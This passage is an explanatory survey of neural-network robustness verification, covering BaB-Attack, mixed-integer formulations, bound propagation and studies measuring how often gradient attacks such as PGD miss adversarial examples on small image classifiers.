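Any allowed α and β give a valid bound, so the program can stop adjusting them at any time. A linear program with the same unit bounds would give a bound at least as tight. But bound propagation consists mainly of matrix multiplications, which a GPU can perform for thousands of parts at once, and in practice being able to process more parts usually matters more than the slightly looser bounds.

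### Broad searches and deep ones

Verifiers usually split the part with the worst bound next. This suits a proof, which has to discard every part but doesn't have to reach the bottom of the tree anywhere. Splitting a part tightens the bounds of its two halves, so the next part to split is often elsewhere in the tree. Zhang and colleagues describe the resulting tree as wide but shallow.

An attacker needs only one input, but that input determines the state of every ReLU, so it lies at the bottom of the tree. With 100 unstable ReLUs, a full tree of depth 20 has about a million leaves, each with 80 undecided ReLUs. A single path reaches the bottom after 100 splits. An attacker therefore does better to follow a few promising paths to the bottom, even though this leaves most of the tree unexplored.

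### How BaB-Attack searches

BaB-Attack starts from a pool of inputs that the network still labels correctly but whose margins are just below zero. It fills the pool using a version of PGD with deliberately varied starting points. It keeps a fixed number of inputs with the highest margins, all with different activation patterns, and every later stage can add better ones.

One half of the method works from the top of the tree downwards on GPUs, using *beam search*, which keeps a limited number of parts at each stage. It splits D ReLUs at once, which produces 2^D parts, and α,β-CROWN bounds the margin in each. The search discards parts whose bound is below zero and draws K of the others at random, giving a part with bound U a weight of e^(0.1·U). Parts with higher bounds are therefore more likely to survive. Each survivor again splits into 2^D parts, so every round goes D levels deeper. (The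 paper subtracts the logits in the opposite order, so its bounds are lower bounds and its search favours the most negative ones.)

Once the beam search has fixed many of the switches, a MIP solver searches the most promising branches of the tree for an adversarial example, so the beam search does not have to reach the bottom. These *sub-MIPs* have far fewer free switches than the original problem.

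*Diving* shrinks the sub-MIPs further by fixing switches without trying the alternative. General solvers dive too, but BaB-Attack uses the pool to choose which switches to fix. With a threshold of 90%, it fixes every ReLU that has the same state in at least 90% of the near misses, assuming that an adversarial example probably shares that state.

The other half works from the bottom up on CPUs. It takes a promising near miss, fixes most ReLUs in their states at that input, and leaves free those whose states differ across the pool. A MIP solver then looks for the largest margin in this neighbourhood, a method known in operations research as *large-neighbourhood search*. Running PGD again from the near miss did not help, because PGD or a stronger attack had already optimised it. If the sub-MIP finds only a better near miss, that input joins the pool for another round.

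Suppose the pool has ten inputs, diving uses a threshold of 90%, and the neighbourhood search frees a ReLU if at least 30% of the pool is in the minority.

| Near misses in which the ReLU is on | Diving | Neighbourhood search |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | Fixes it on | Keeps its state in the chosen near miss |
| 8 of 10 | Leaves it free | Keeps its state in the chosen near miss |
| 6 of 10 | Leaves it free | Frees it |

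Diving can also go wrong. In the small network, every failed PGD run ends at x = −1 or between 0 and 0.5, and h1 is off at all these points. Diving on that pool would fix h1 off and exclude every adversarial example. But the bounds show that the largest margin with h1 off is −0.2, so the beam search discards that part and continues with h1 on, where the adversarial examples are. Zhang and colleagues likewise warn that too much diving leaves too small a space to search.

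With backtracking, the beam search could be made complete. Zhang and colleagues chose speed instead, so a failed run of BaB-Attack proves nothing.

### Results on unsettled inputs

Zhang and colleagues tested eight classifiers of digits or small colour photographs on 10,000 images each. They first ran AutoAttack and two versions of PGD, each with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts, and then tried to prove the remaining images robust with α,β-CROWN. They compared BaB-Attack with the solver Gurobi only on images that these methods had neither attacked successfully nor proved robust.

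Two of the classifiers were among the largest that Tjeng and colleagues had used to test their integer programs. Both had training designed to make proofs easier, and by 2022 the attacks and the verifier had together settled all but one of the images tested on these two classifiers. The other six had adversarial training, which leaves networks much harder to verify.

| Classifier | Unsettled images | Solved by Gurobi | Mean seconds | Solved by BaB-Attack | Mean seconds |
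|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, A | 47 | 20 | 66 | 20 | 36 |
| Digits, B | 616 | 20 | 2,210 | 32 | 167 |
| Photographs, C | 151 | 3 | 989 | 3 | 55 |
| Photographs, D | 265 | 1 | 867 | 1 | 96 |
| Photographs, E | 914 | 3 | 1,852 | 6 | 108 |
| Photographs, F | 1,207 | 9 | 938 | 26 | 66 |

"Solved" here means the method found an adversarial example. BaB-Attack found 88 and Gurobi 56. BaB-Attack was less than twice as fast as Gurobi on classifier A and 9 to 18 times as fast on the other five. Gurobi was a fairly strong baseline because it used tight unit bounds from α-CROWN, which the original encoding of Tjeng and colleagues did not have. Both methods had eight CPU cores and an hour per image, but BaB-Attack also used GPUs. The speed ratios are approximate because the averages leave out runs that timed out and the two methods did not always solve the same number of images.

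Six other attacks, some with far more steps than usual, did much worse on the same images. Square Attack found seven adversarial examples, all on the digit classifiers, and none of the others found more than two. Zhang and colleagues plotted the failures for four classifiers, and on those four BaB-Attack also came closer to changing the label than the attacks they had run first.

Even so, BaB-Attack settled fewer than 3% of the 3,200 unsettled images. On classifier F, the attacks and the verifier had bounded the adversarial error between 78.9% and 91.0%. The 26 new adversarial examples raised the lower bound to 79.2%. The remaining images may be robust or may have adversarial examples that the search missed.

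Zhang and colleagues also tested which parts of the method matter. Classifier A's total is out of the 20 images that the full method solved.

| Version | Solved on A | Solved on B |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, parts chosen at random | 8 | 4 |
| Beam search guided by bounds | 16 | 6 |
| Guided beam search and diving | 16 | 10 |
| Guided beam search and neighbourhood search | 20 | 31 |
| All three | 20 | 32 |

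On B, the harder classifier, adding neighbourhood search raised the total from 6 to 31. The search runs an ordinary MIP solver on CPUs, so the results support giving the solver smaller, better-chosen problems more than they support replacing it.

BaB-Attack often takes a few minutes per image, whereas a gradient attack takes a few seconds. Zhang and colleagues recommend it only for inputs on which faster attacks have failed, and do not intend it for vision models too large for current verifiers.

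### Tighter formulations and cuts

Integer programming researchers also try to speed up slow solvers by giving them a better formulation. The triangle from the basic encoding does not account for the separate inputs in a ReLU's weighted sum.

Let y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), where both inputs range from 0 to 1. The weighted sum lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so the top edge of the triangle is y ≤ 0.25·(x₁ + x₂). At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, this bound allows y = 0.25, although the ReLU outputs 0 there. The constraint y ≤ 0.5·x₂ is also valid, and it forces y to be 0 at that point.

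*Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* derives linear constraints that together give the tightest possible relaxation of a single ReLU whose inputs lie in a box. There is one constraint for each subset of the inputs, so a ReLU connected to 784 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ of them. The solver therefore starts with the basic encoding and adds a constraint only when the current relaxed solution violates it. Finding the most violated constraint is quick because the solver can decide separately whether each input belongs in the subset.

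*Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* divides a unit's inputs into groups and introduces separate variables for each group's share of the weighted sum. A single group reproduces the basic encoding, and one group per input gives the tightest relaxation. In the example, one group allows y = 0.25 at the point above, while two groups force y = 0. Using more groups tightens the bounds but enlarges the linear program at every node of the search tree.

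A tighter formulation can be slower overall. Yuan and colleagues found an extreme case in the travelling salesman problem, where the goal is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The formulation with the tightest known relaxation solved none of 100 problems with 100 cities within ten minutes each. A looser formulation from 1978 solved all of them in about eight seconds on average.

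Bound propagation can also use extra constraints without solving a linear program. Suppose we want an upper bound on y − x₂ in the two-input example. The triangle alone gives 0.25·x₁ − 0.75·x₂, which can reach 0.25. Since 0.5·x₂ − y is never negative, we can add it to the objective, just as we added the constraint from a split. The y terms cancel and leave −0.5·x₂, which is at most 0, the true maximum. Verifiers can take a cutting plane from a MIP solver, give it a multiplier and apply it to thousands of parts on a GPU. Zhou and colleagues list multi-unit cutting planes as one of the established ways to strengthen bound propagation.

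### Fewer switches

In *SART*, Xu, Zhang and Du (2026) question whether every unstable ReLU needs a 0-1 variable. Some in the last hidden layer do not. Suppose we maximise B − C = 4·h1 − 0.8·h2 in the small network. Since h2 has a negative weight, the solver makes it as small as the constraints h2 ≥ 0 and h2 ≥ −x allow. This gives max(0, −x), the correct ReLU value, without a 0-1 variable. h1 still needs one because its weight is positive, so the solver makes it as large as possible.

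On average, this removes about half the switches in the last hidden layer if positive and negative weights are equally common. It does not work in earlier layers because their outputs appear in constraints rather than in the objective. Xu and colleagues extend its use with LayerABS, a program that computes bounds one layer at a time. While LayerABS bounds a layer's units, the layer before it is temporarily the last hidden layer, so that layer needs only about half its switches. The tighter bounds then show that more units in later layers are always on or always off.

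Tests of the encoding alone used ten networks that classify digits or small photographs, with 100 images per network and a limit of 2,000 seconds per image. The encoding cut the average time, including timeouts, by 1.8% to 23.5%, and each network had one to six fewer timeouts. On the largest network, 78 of the 100 images still timed out.

LayerABS did much better. The table gives timeouts per 100 images on six digit classifiers, where 5 × 50 means five layers of 50 units.

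| Network | LayerABS | MIPVerify | β-CROWN on a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 50 | 13 | 20 | 53 |
| 5 × 80 | 17 | 30 | 51 |
| 6 × 100 | 17 | 34 | 49 |
| 9 × 100 | 16 | 33 | 55 |
| 10 × 80 | 10 | 23 | 42 |
| 9 × 200 | 25 | 47 | 41 |

Most of LayerABS's advantage comes from its layer-by-layer bounds. When Xu and colleagues compared LayerABS's new encoding with the ordinary one, they found that the new encoding reduced running time by only 2.8% to 8.6%.

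These results show that specialised branch and bound is not always faster. Even MIPVerify had fewer timeouts than β-CROWN on five of the six networks, and β-CROWN had fewer only on the largest. But the comparison probably understates what the specialised approach can do. β-CROWN reported no adversarial examples on any network, although LayerABS found 12 on the smallest, so β-CROWN seems to have run without a gradient attack. It was also no faster on a GPU than on a CPU, which suggests that the experiment made little use of the GPU's ability to process many parts at once.

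### Warm starts

Verification often requires solving a series of similar problems, such as the same image with several values of ε. Bosman and colleagues save a solver's search tree and cutting planes after one problem and use them to start the next, which is called a *warm start*. If only the constants on the right-hand side of the constraints change, each node's old solution still provides a valid bound for the new problem. If the coefficients change, the solver can keep the shape of the tree but must recompute the bounds.

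They tested this on three fully connected digit classifiers with the open-source solver SYMPHONY. Cold starts, meaning runs from scratch, had a one-hour limit.

| Change from the solved problem | Network | Cold start, mean seconds | Warm start, mean seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger ε, both robust | mnist-net | 538 | 16 |
| Larger ε, both robust | 256x2 | 730 | 83 |
| Larger ε, both robust | 256x4 | 503 | 21 |
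| Smaller ε, neither robust | 256x2 | 142 | 731 |
| Different image | mnist-net | 1,333 | 218 |
| Different network | 256x4 as listed | 978 | 350 |

Warm starts also settled 170 problems that had timed out from scratch, in each case starting from a smaller or nearby ε at which the network was robust. When both problems had adversarial examples, warm starts slowed down 116 of 120 cases. An old search tree helps show where no adversarial example can be, but that is of little use when the solver could find one quickly. When the network changed, warm starts sped up 54 problems and slowed down 43.

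Bosman and colleagues caution that their baseline is not state of the art. SYMPHONY had no gradient attack and no bound propagation, and better bounds might remove much of the work that a warm start saves. They suggest trying warm starts in α,β-CROWN next.

### Formulations written by language models

Yuan and colleagues built FormuEvo, a system that uses language models to rewrite formulations. One problem they applied it to was finding the smallest l1 change to an input that makes a neural network produce a chosen wrong label. FormuEvo developed its formulation on networks with 20 inputs and 80 hidden units, and they tested that formulation on networks with 40 inputs and 160 hidden units. The speed-up was smaller than on a tiling puzzle from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where FormuEvo achieved its largest gain.

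The standard formulation took 69.5 seconds on average and solved 71 of 100 problems within ten minutes. FormuEvo's formulation took 21.4 seconds and solved 86. Adding the triangle constraints to the standard formulation, as an earlier language-model system had done, only reduced the average time to 67.6 seconds and raised the number solved to 73.

The winning formulation splits each input's change into an increase and a decrease, and replaces the single constant M for each ReLU with separate bounds l and u. Tjeng and colleagues had already used separate bounds in 2017. Yuan and colleagues cite that work as the source of their standard formulation, but their version uses a single M. FormuEvo therefore rediscovered a known improvement automatically, and its threefold speed-up is over a weaker encoding than the best published one.

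### Ising machines

An Ising machine is hardware built to search for the values of binary variables that minimise a quadratic function. In *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) use one to choose the switches, while an ordinary computer handles the continuous variables. In this method, called Benders decomposition, the Ising machine proposes an activation pattern (a setting of the switches), and a linear program checks whether any allowed input produces it. If none does, the linear program returns a constraint that rules out the pattern, and the machine proposes another.

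The method is fast only if each constraint rules out many patterns. Li and colleagues use Helly's theorem, which implies that if a finite collection of half-spaces in d dimensions has no common point, then some d + 1 of them have no common point. In the small network, d = 1. No x is both above 0.5 and below 0, so "h1 on" and "h2 on" are enough to explain the conflict. If the same layer had 20 more ReLUs, a single constraint on h1 and h2 would rule out all 2²⁰ patterns that turn both on. In deeper layers, the explanation also depends on the states of ReLUs in earlier layers.

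On a network with four inputs and 24 ReLUs that detects forged banknotes, the new constraints made the search 13.4 times faster than older Benders constraints did. At the largest perturbation, the average time fell from 20.6 to 1.4 seconds. But the experiment used Gurobi rather than an Ising machine to choose the switches, and it did not include a comparison with an ordinary MIP solver working alone. The theorem is much less helpful for images, because with 784 inputs an explanation may need as many as 785 ReLUs.

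Li and colleagues ran an optical Ising machine on a small classifier of iris flowers. The machine gave the same answers as Gurobi for the ReLU version but took 1.8 to 12 milliseconds, while Gurobi took 0.3 to 1.2. They also report halving the number of 0-1 variables on a digit classifier, but only relative to an encoding with two per ReLU, and the basic encoding already has just one. Their approach saves far more on smooth activation functions, which they enclose between two step functions. With 64 steps, six 0-1 variables can identify the right step, while the simplest encoding uses 64.

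### Clip-and-Verify and VNN-COMP

In the small network, the bound on B − A stayed at 0 after we turned h2 on, because the bounds on h1 were out of date. Existing verifiers usually compute the bounds on hidden units once and keep them for the whole search, since recomputing them after every split would take too long. Clip-and-Verify, by Zhou and colleagues, updates them with little computation, using constraints that the search has already produced.

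*Relaxed clipping* shrinks the range of each input. Turning h2 on requires x ≤ 0, so x now ranges from −1 to 0. The input to h1 is then at most −0.5, so h1 is off, B is 0 and B − A is exactly −1. The search can discard this part for label B without another split.

With several inputs, the new ranges may still include points that break the constraint. Let x₁ and x₂ range from 0 to 1, with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.5. Relaxed clipping reduces both ranges to 0 to 0.5, so the sum could still appear to reach 1. *Complete clipping* uses the constraint itself and gives the correct maximum of 0.5. To maximise a linear function a·x under one constraint g·x ≤ b, it gives the constraint a multiplier β and minimises

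β·b + the largest value of (a − β·g)·x over the box

This function of β consists of straight segments, and its slope can change only where some aᵢ − β·gᵢ equals zero. The program sorts these points and finds the one where the function is lowest, which takes on the order of n·log n steps for n inputs. In the example, β = 1 cancels both coefficients and leaves 0.5. With several constraints, the program adjusts one multiplier at a time, which always gives a valid bound but not necessarily the tightest.

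Zhou and colleagues compared complete clipping with Gurobi's linear programming solver in the same search. Gurobi took 2.47 seconds per round even when limited to ten iterations, while clipping took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU and produced about equally accurate bounds. On some benchmarks, clipping reduced the number of subproblems in the search by up to 96%.

Clip-and-Verify is now part of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), where verifiers are compared on a shared set of networks and properties. α,β-CROWN is a specialised tool built on bound propagation and GPUs, not a general MIP solver.

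The networks involved can be considerably larger than those in the 2026 work on formulations. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 units, where 800 to 1,600 units are unstable. Recomputing all its bounds can take 10 seconds for each part of the search, while updating them after relaxed clipping takes 0.3 seconds. Xu and colleagues' networks had at most about 1,800 hidden units in total, and Yuan and colleagues' had 160.

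α,β-CROWN is not purely a bound-propagation tool, however. Zhang and colleagues have built BaB-Attack into it, so it can also call a MIP solver on small parts of the search when gradient attacks and bounds leave an input unsettled.

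## How much gradient attacks miss, and what it costs to find out

Only a complete search can establish what a gradient attack misses. A few studies have run both on the same images, but they measure the attack's shortfall in different ways. Some measure how much farther the attack's adversarial example is from the original image than the nearest one is. Others fix a distance ε and count the vulnerable images on which the attack fails. An image is vulnerable if the classifier labels it correctly but an adversarial example exists within ε of it. An attack can do very well on distance and still miss many vulnerable images.

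### The Carlini-Wagner attack and proven distances

In their 2017 comparison, Carlini and colleagues used Reluplex, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver by Katz and colleagues, rather than a MIP solver. An SMT solver decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. Reluplex handles each ReLU as its own condition instead of giving it a 0-1 variable.

The experiment used ten images of digits, each with the nine other digits as targets, which gave 90 searches for each network and norm. The Carlini-Wagner attack supplied a first adversarial example. Reluplex then checked whether one existed closer to the original image, repeatedly halving the range of possible distances until it was narrower than 0.001. The two networks had the same design, but one had ordinary training and the other had adversarial training. The averages below cover only the searches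 that finished.

| Training | Norm | Searches finished | Attack's mean distance | Mean least distance | Mean reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | l∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial | l∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary | l1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarial | l1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

In the l∞ norm, the nearest adversarial example was on average about 12% closer to the original image than the one the attack found, so the attack overshot the minimum distance by about 13%. In individual cases the nearest example was often 30% or 40% closer. For one image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, it was 21% to 47% closer, depending on which wrong label the attack targeted. When the attack did badly for one wrong label, it often did badly for others on the same image, so targeting all nine wrong labels does not give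 nine independent chances of finding a close example.

The l1 searches were slow partly because of the solver. Reluplex needs absolute values written as ReLUs, using |x| = ReLU(2x) − x, which adds 784 ReLUs to a network with fewer than 100. A MIP formulation can express the same distance with linear inequalities alone. Six finished searches are too few to support the 34.9% figure, and Carlini and colleagues disregard it.

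Exact distances also make it possible to test whether adversarial training works. If an attack needs larger changes to fool a retrained network, the network may be more robust, or the attack may work less well on it. Reluplex finished the l∞ search on both the original and retrained networks in 35 cases, and across these the mean distance to the nearest adversarial example rose from 0.039 to 0.165. The training therefore made the network more robust on average, although the nearest example moved closer in seven of the 35 cases.

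MIP solvers soon sped up such measurements. On digit classifiers with two or three layers of 20 units, Tjeng and colleagues found the smallest l∞ distances 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex did.

### PGD with a fixed limit

Tjeng and colleagues also ran PGD and their MIP solver on all 10,000 images of a digit test set. They tested four kinds of network, one of them at four values of ε. The solver found an adversarial example for every image on which PGD succeeded, and for others that PGD missed.

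The share missed in the table excludes images that the classifier gets wrong without any change, since those need no attack. For the small convolutional network at ε = 0.1, the solver found that 4.38 − 1.89 = 2.49% of the test images were vulnerable. PGD missed 4.38 − 4.11 = 0.27% of the test images, which is 11% of the vulnerable ones.

| Network and training | ε | Test error | Error found by PGD | Adversarial error from MIP | Vulnerable images PGD missed | Mean seconds for MIP |
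|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, linear-programming bounds | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% | 3.52 |
| Same design, retrained | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% | 7.32 |
| Same design, retrained | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% | 5.13 |
| Same design, retrained | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% | 5.07 |
| Fully connected, PGD attacks | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.68% | 11% | 3.69 |
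| Small convolutional, PGD attacks | 0.1 | 0.96% | 4.10% | 4.21–7.21% | 3–50% | 135.74 |
| Fully connected, semidefinite bounds | 0.1 | 4.18% | 11.51% | 14.36–30.81% | 28–72% | 312.43 |

The last two rows contain ranges because the solver reached its 20-minute limit on some images. At ε = 0.4, PGD missed 976 of 2,285 vulnerable images. That setting is extreme, since changing each pixel by at most 0.5 is enough to turn any image uniform grey. The network also mislabels a quarter of the unaltered images.

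PGD still came closer to the true adversarial error than the best certificates available at the time. For the network at ε = 0.4, the exact error was 48.98%. PGD's lower bound of 39.22% was about 10 points too low, and the certificates' upper bound of 62.49% was about 13.5 points too high. PGD was also closer in the other four rows with exact values. For the same design at ε = 0.1, PGD was 0.27 points too low and the certificates were 1.44 points too high.

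A better-configured PGD attack might have missed less. Tjeng and colleagues call theirs strong, but they do not report the number or size of its steps, and their analysis of the misses uses a single random start. Restarts matter at large ε. In Mądry and colleagues' tests with changes of up to 0.3, one run found a quarter to a third fewer vulnerable images than 20 runs with the same number of steps. This shortfall is at least as large as the 21% that PGD missed at the same ε in the table, although the networks differ. The table is therefore good evidence about a basic PGD attack, but weaker evidence about what a careful attacker would miss.

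Checking the whole test set at ε = 0.1 with the commercial solver Gurobi took about ten hours for the first network, roughly as long as training it. At the average times reported for the open-source solvers, the same job would take about 53 hours with Cbc and 99 with GLPK. GLPK would also leave almost 4% of the images undecided, compared with the 0.27% that PGD missed, so it would give a less precise adversarial error for this network than the attack does.

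### Why the misses lie close to ε

Tjeng and colleagues grouped the vulnerable images by the exact distance from each one to its nearest adversarial example. PGD nearly always succeeded when this distance was small, and its success rate dropped sharply as the distance approached ε.

PGD finds an adversarial example only if it starts at a point from which the gradient leads to one. When the nearest adversarial example is very close to the original image, adversarial examples usually take up a large part of the perturbation set, so many starting points work. They may take up only a small part of the set if the nearest one is just inside its boundary.

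In the small network, the label changes at x = 0.75, and PGD reaches that region only from starting points above 0.5. Those points make up 25% of the set when ε = 1 and (0.76 − 0.5)/1.52, or 17%, when ε = 0.76. The difference grows quickly with the number of inputs. If ten inputs each behaved like x and all had to reach that region, the chance of success from a random start would be about 45 times smaller at ε = 0.76 than at ε = 1.

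Distance to the limit does not fully explain PGD's misses, because even for images with the same least distance, PGD succeeded less often on the networks trained for larger ε. The rising miss rates in the table therefore partly reflect differences between networks, so raising ε for a single network could have a different effect.

Tjeng and colleagues point out that a developer could exploit the pattern by training a network so that as many of its adversarial examples as possible lie just inside ε. The network would do well in a PGD test and still be vulnerable.

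### Seven attacks against exact distances

Marro and Lombardi ran the largest of these comparisons in 2023. They trained 18 small classifiers, nine on digits and nine on colour photographs, with between 1,922 and 79,510 parameters. Each set of nine combined three network designs with three kinds of training: ordinary, adversarial, and adversarial with extra steps to make the network easier to verify. They attacked about 2,250 images per classifier with seven methods and kept the closest adversarial example found for each image. Then they ran MIPVerify, Tjeng and colleagues' software, to find the smallest l∞ distance to any adversarial example.

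The pool of attacks overshot that distance by an average of 4.1% on digits and 2.2% on photographs. No single attack did as well.

| Attack | Excess over least distance, digits | Excess, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random noise | 414% | 1,207% |
| FGSM | 44% | 32% |
| DeepFool | 22% | 6% |
| Brendel-Bethge | 19% | 509% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 18% | 11% |
| PGD | 11% | 19% |
| Basic iterative method | 11% | 20% |
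| Closest result of all seven | 4.1% | 2.2% |

The basic iterative method is closely related to PGD. DeepFool repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest label boundary, while the Brendel-Bethge attack starts from an input that is already misclassified and follows the boundary towards the original image. Brendel-Bethge does very poorly on average, but it sometimes finds the closest example of any attack, so leaving it out would raise the pool's excess on photographs from 2.2% to 2.5%. Leaving out FGSM and random noise would not change the excess.

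With faster settings, the pool's excess was 4.7% on digits and 2.0% on photographs, so the extra computation of the slower settings helped little. The fast attacks took about eight hours on one desktop with a six-core processor and an ordinary graphics card, or less than a second for each of the roughly 40,600 combinations of image and network.

The whole study took about 45,000 core-hours on a computing cluster, or about 1.1 core-hours per combination. This total includes the slower attacks and test runs as well as exact search. Core-hours are not directly comparable with hours on a machine with a graphics card, but the difference is still enormous. Marro and Lombardi also helped the exact search by giving MIPVerify the attack pool's distance as a starting limit. MIPVerify first had two minutes to find any solution within a slightly larger distance, then up to two hours to prove an optimum.

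The results exclude cases in which MIPVerify did not prove the optimum, on average 12% for digits and 16% for photographs. The adversarial examples from the attacks and the solver are public as the UG100 dataset, so new attacks can be compared with known minimum distances without repeating the exact search.

### How a small distance error becomes a large miss rate

The average excess of 4% comes from seven tuned attacks and the miss rate of 43% from a basic PGD attack, so part of the apparent difference in quality is real. But the same attack can also have a low average excess and a high miss rate.

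Suppose an attack on the small network returns x = 0.78 when the nearest tie is at 0.75, an excess of 4%. The attack correctly finds nothing at ε = 0.7, where the network is robust, and correctly finds a vulnerability at ε = 1. It misses an existing adversarial example only if ε lies between 0.75 and 0.78.

An attack that overshoots the least distance by a fraction g misses the images whose least distance lies between ε/(1 + g) and ε. If the least distances of the vulnerable images are spread evenly from 0 to ε, the attack misses g/(1 + g) of them, or 3.8% when g is 4%. The share changes little if a few large errors account for the 4% average. An attack that was exact on 90% of images and overshot by 40% on the rest would miss 2.9%.

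An attack can miss many more images when their least distances cluster just below ε. Let ε be 0.1, and suppose half of the vulnerable images have least distances spread evenly between 0.095 and 0.1. An attack that overshoots by 4% misses every image with a least distance above 0.0962, which is about three quarters of this group, or 38% of all vulnerable images. Robust training may well produce such clusters, since it rewards a network for moving adversarial examples beyond the chosen ε but not for moving them much farther.

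These formulas allow a rough check of the two studies against each other. Tjeng and colleagues measured a miss rate of 11% of vulnerable images at ε = 0.1. If distances are evenly spread, that corresponds to an excess of 12%, close to the 11% that Marro and Lombardi found for PGD alone on digits. The 43% miss rate at ε = 0.4 would require an excess of about 75%, far more than PGD shows in UG100, so something else must contribute. Clustering near ε, the single start and the unusual network are all plausible causes, but the published figures are not enough to separate them.

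The calculation is only approximate for PGD with a fixed ε, because PGD looks for any adversarial example in the set, not the nearest one. It may find one far from the original input, or find none even when one is close.

Distance errors matter less if they are predictable. Marro and Lombardi found that the pool's distance and the true distance lie close to a straight line, with an average R² above 0.99. For each network, they fitted a line that the true distance should fall below in only 1% of cases. On images not used for fitting, it fell below the line in 0.9% to 1.3% of cases for 35 of the 36 combinations of network and attack settings, and in 4.1% for the other. Someone could therefore run the attacks, apply the correction and judge, with a known error rate, whether an image is robust. This would not be a proof, and fitting the line requires exact distances from the same network, so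 the method is hard to apply where exact search is too slow.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies rarely compare attacks with exact optima on many images. *E-Globe* (2026) uses a MIP solver as a reference on only ten digit images. It then uses 100 colour photographs to compare PGD with its own method, which solves a nonlinear program to find inputs with a large margin. PGD took 0.002 seconds on average, but the gap between its result and the optimum often exceeded 0.2. The new method kept the gap below 0.005 on all 100 photographs.

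These figures do not mean that PGD gave many wrong verdicts, because an attack can find a misclassified input, which settles whether one exists, and still be far from the largest margin. An average of 0.002 seconds also leaves time for very few steps. *E-Globe* counts PGD as giving no bound when the attack finds no adversarial example, although the margin of any allowed input is a valid lower bound on the largest margin.

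For larger networks, researchers usually have to settle for a range that contains the true worst case. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) tests one digit classifier and two photograph classifiers in the l2 norm, using PGD for one end of the range and a certified bound for the other. Its certified bounds are much closer to PGD's results than α-CROWN's are. If the range is narrow, both ends must be close to the true worst case. The comparison cannot show whether a wide range is due to a weak attack or a loose bound, but the exact values of Tjeng and colleagues suggest that the bound is often the cause.

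Scionis and colleagues compare attacks with the best result from a large pool of attacks. UG100 gives this practice some support, because a pool of seven came within a few percent of the optimum. But the networks were small, and just tuning the slower attack settings took about three months.

### When time runs out

The methods also differ in what they leave behind if they have to stop early.

| Search | If it has found an adversarial example | If it has not |
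|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack | The example, whose distance is an upper limit on the least distance | The best input tried, which has a negative margin |
| MIP for the largest margin | The example and an upper limit on the largest margin | A lower and an upper limit on the largest margin |
| MIP for the nearest example | The example and a lower limit on the least distance | A lower limit on the least distance |
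| Reluplex with repeated halving | The closest example so far and the largest distance proved safe | The largest distance proved safe |
| Relaxation alone | It cannot find one | An upper limit on the largest margin |

According to *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025), a model is provably robust if the solver finds no adversarial example. This holds only if the solver has finished its search.

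The three main comparisons treat unfinished searches differently, which affects their headline figures. Carlini and colleagues also report averages over all 90 searches, using the closest example known when a search ran out of time. For the ordinary network in the l∞ norm, including the unfinished searches lowers the mean reduction from 11.6% to 6.0%. This makes the attack look better only because Reluplex had too little time to improve on the attack's examples.

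Marro and Lombardi's averages exclude unfinished cases. If the attacks had overshot by 20% in all of those cases, the average excess would rise from 4.1% to about 6% for digits and from 2.2% to about 5% for photographs. The attacks would look noticeably worse, though still good on average.

Tjeng and colleagues count unfinished images as undecided and report a range, which is the most transparent of the three treatments. Attacks give a lower bound on the adversarial error, as *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) notes, and certificates give an upper bound. On the network with the widest range, an older method had already certified 372 of the images on which the MIP solver ran out of time, so combining the two would lower the upper bound from 30.8% to 27.1%.

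Tjeng and colleagues therefore recommend running fast attacks and incomplete verifiers first, and using exact search only on the images they leave undecided. For their small convolutional design, this would leave 171 of 10,000 images for exact search at ε = 0.1 and 2,327 at ε = 0.4. This makes exact search most useful at large ε, but it must also be run on the most images there.

### Are the solvable cases typical?

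Every figure for how much attacks miss comes from networks and images on which exact search finished. If those networks and images are unusual, the figures may not apply to others.

In the results of Carlini and colleagues, the Reluplex searches that finished were mostly those where the attack had already found a close adversarial example. On the ordinary network in the l∞ norm, the attack's mean distance was 0.042 for the 38 finished searches, and the published averages imply about 0.078 for the other 52. The unfinished searches had larger attack distances for the other network and norm too. The gap between the attack's distance and the true minimum could therefore be larger or smaller in the unfinished cases than in the finished ones.

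Marro and Lombardi spent about four months looking for network designs and training settings that balanced accuracy against MIPVerify's ability to finish. The resulting photograph classifiers label only 32% to 56% of unaltered images correctly. Even so, MIPVerify proved the optimum in 56% to 100% of cases, depending on the network. The networks with the most unfinished cases did not have especially large gaps in the finished ones. The network with 56% of its cases finished had an average gap of 1.4%, while a digit classifier with 97% finished had the largest average gap, 8.8%.

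The networks of Tjeng and colleagues all had some form of robust training, which leaves far fewer unstable ReLUs than ordinary training does. One network was so closely tuned to its training ε of 0.1 that its number of unstable ReLUs rose abruptly once the allowed change per pixel exceeded 0.102. An exact search that is fast at 0.1 may therefore not be fast at 0.11.

Results on robustly trained networks may also understate how well attacks work on ordinary ones. UG100 can be used to test this directly because it includes each network design with both ordinary and robust training. The table shows how much the distances found by the attack pool exceed the least distance on average.

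| Design | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, A | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Digits, B | 3.4% | 4.3% |
| Digits, C | 4.5% | 8.8% |
| Photographs, A | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Photographs, B | 1.4% | 3.2% |
| Photographs, C | 2.1% | 3.1% |

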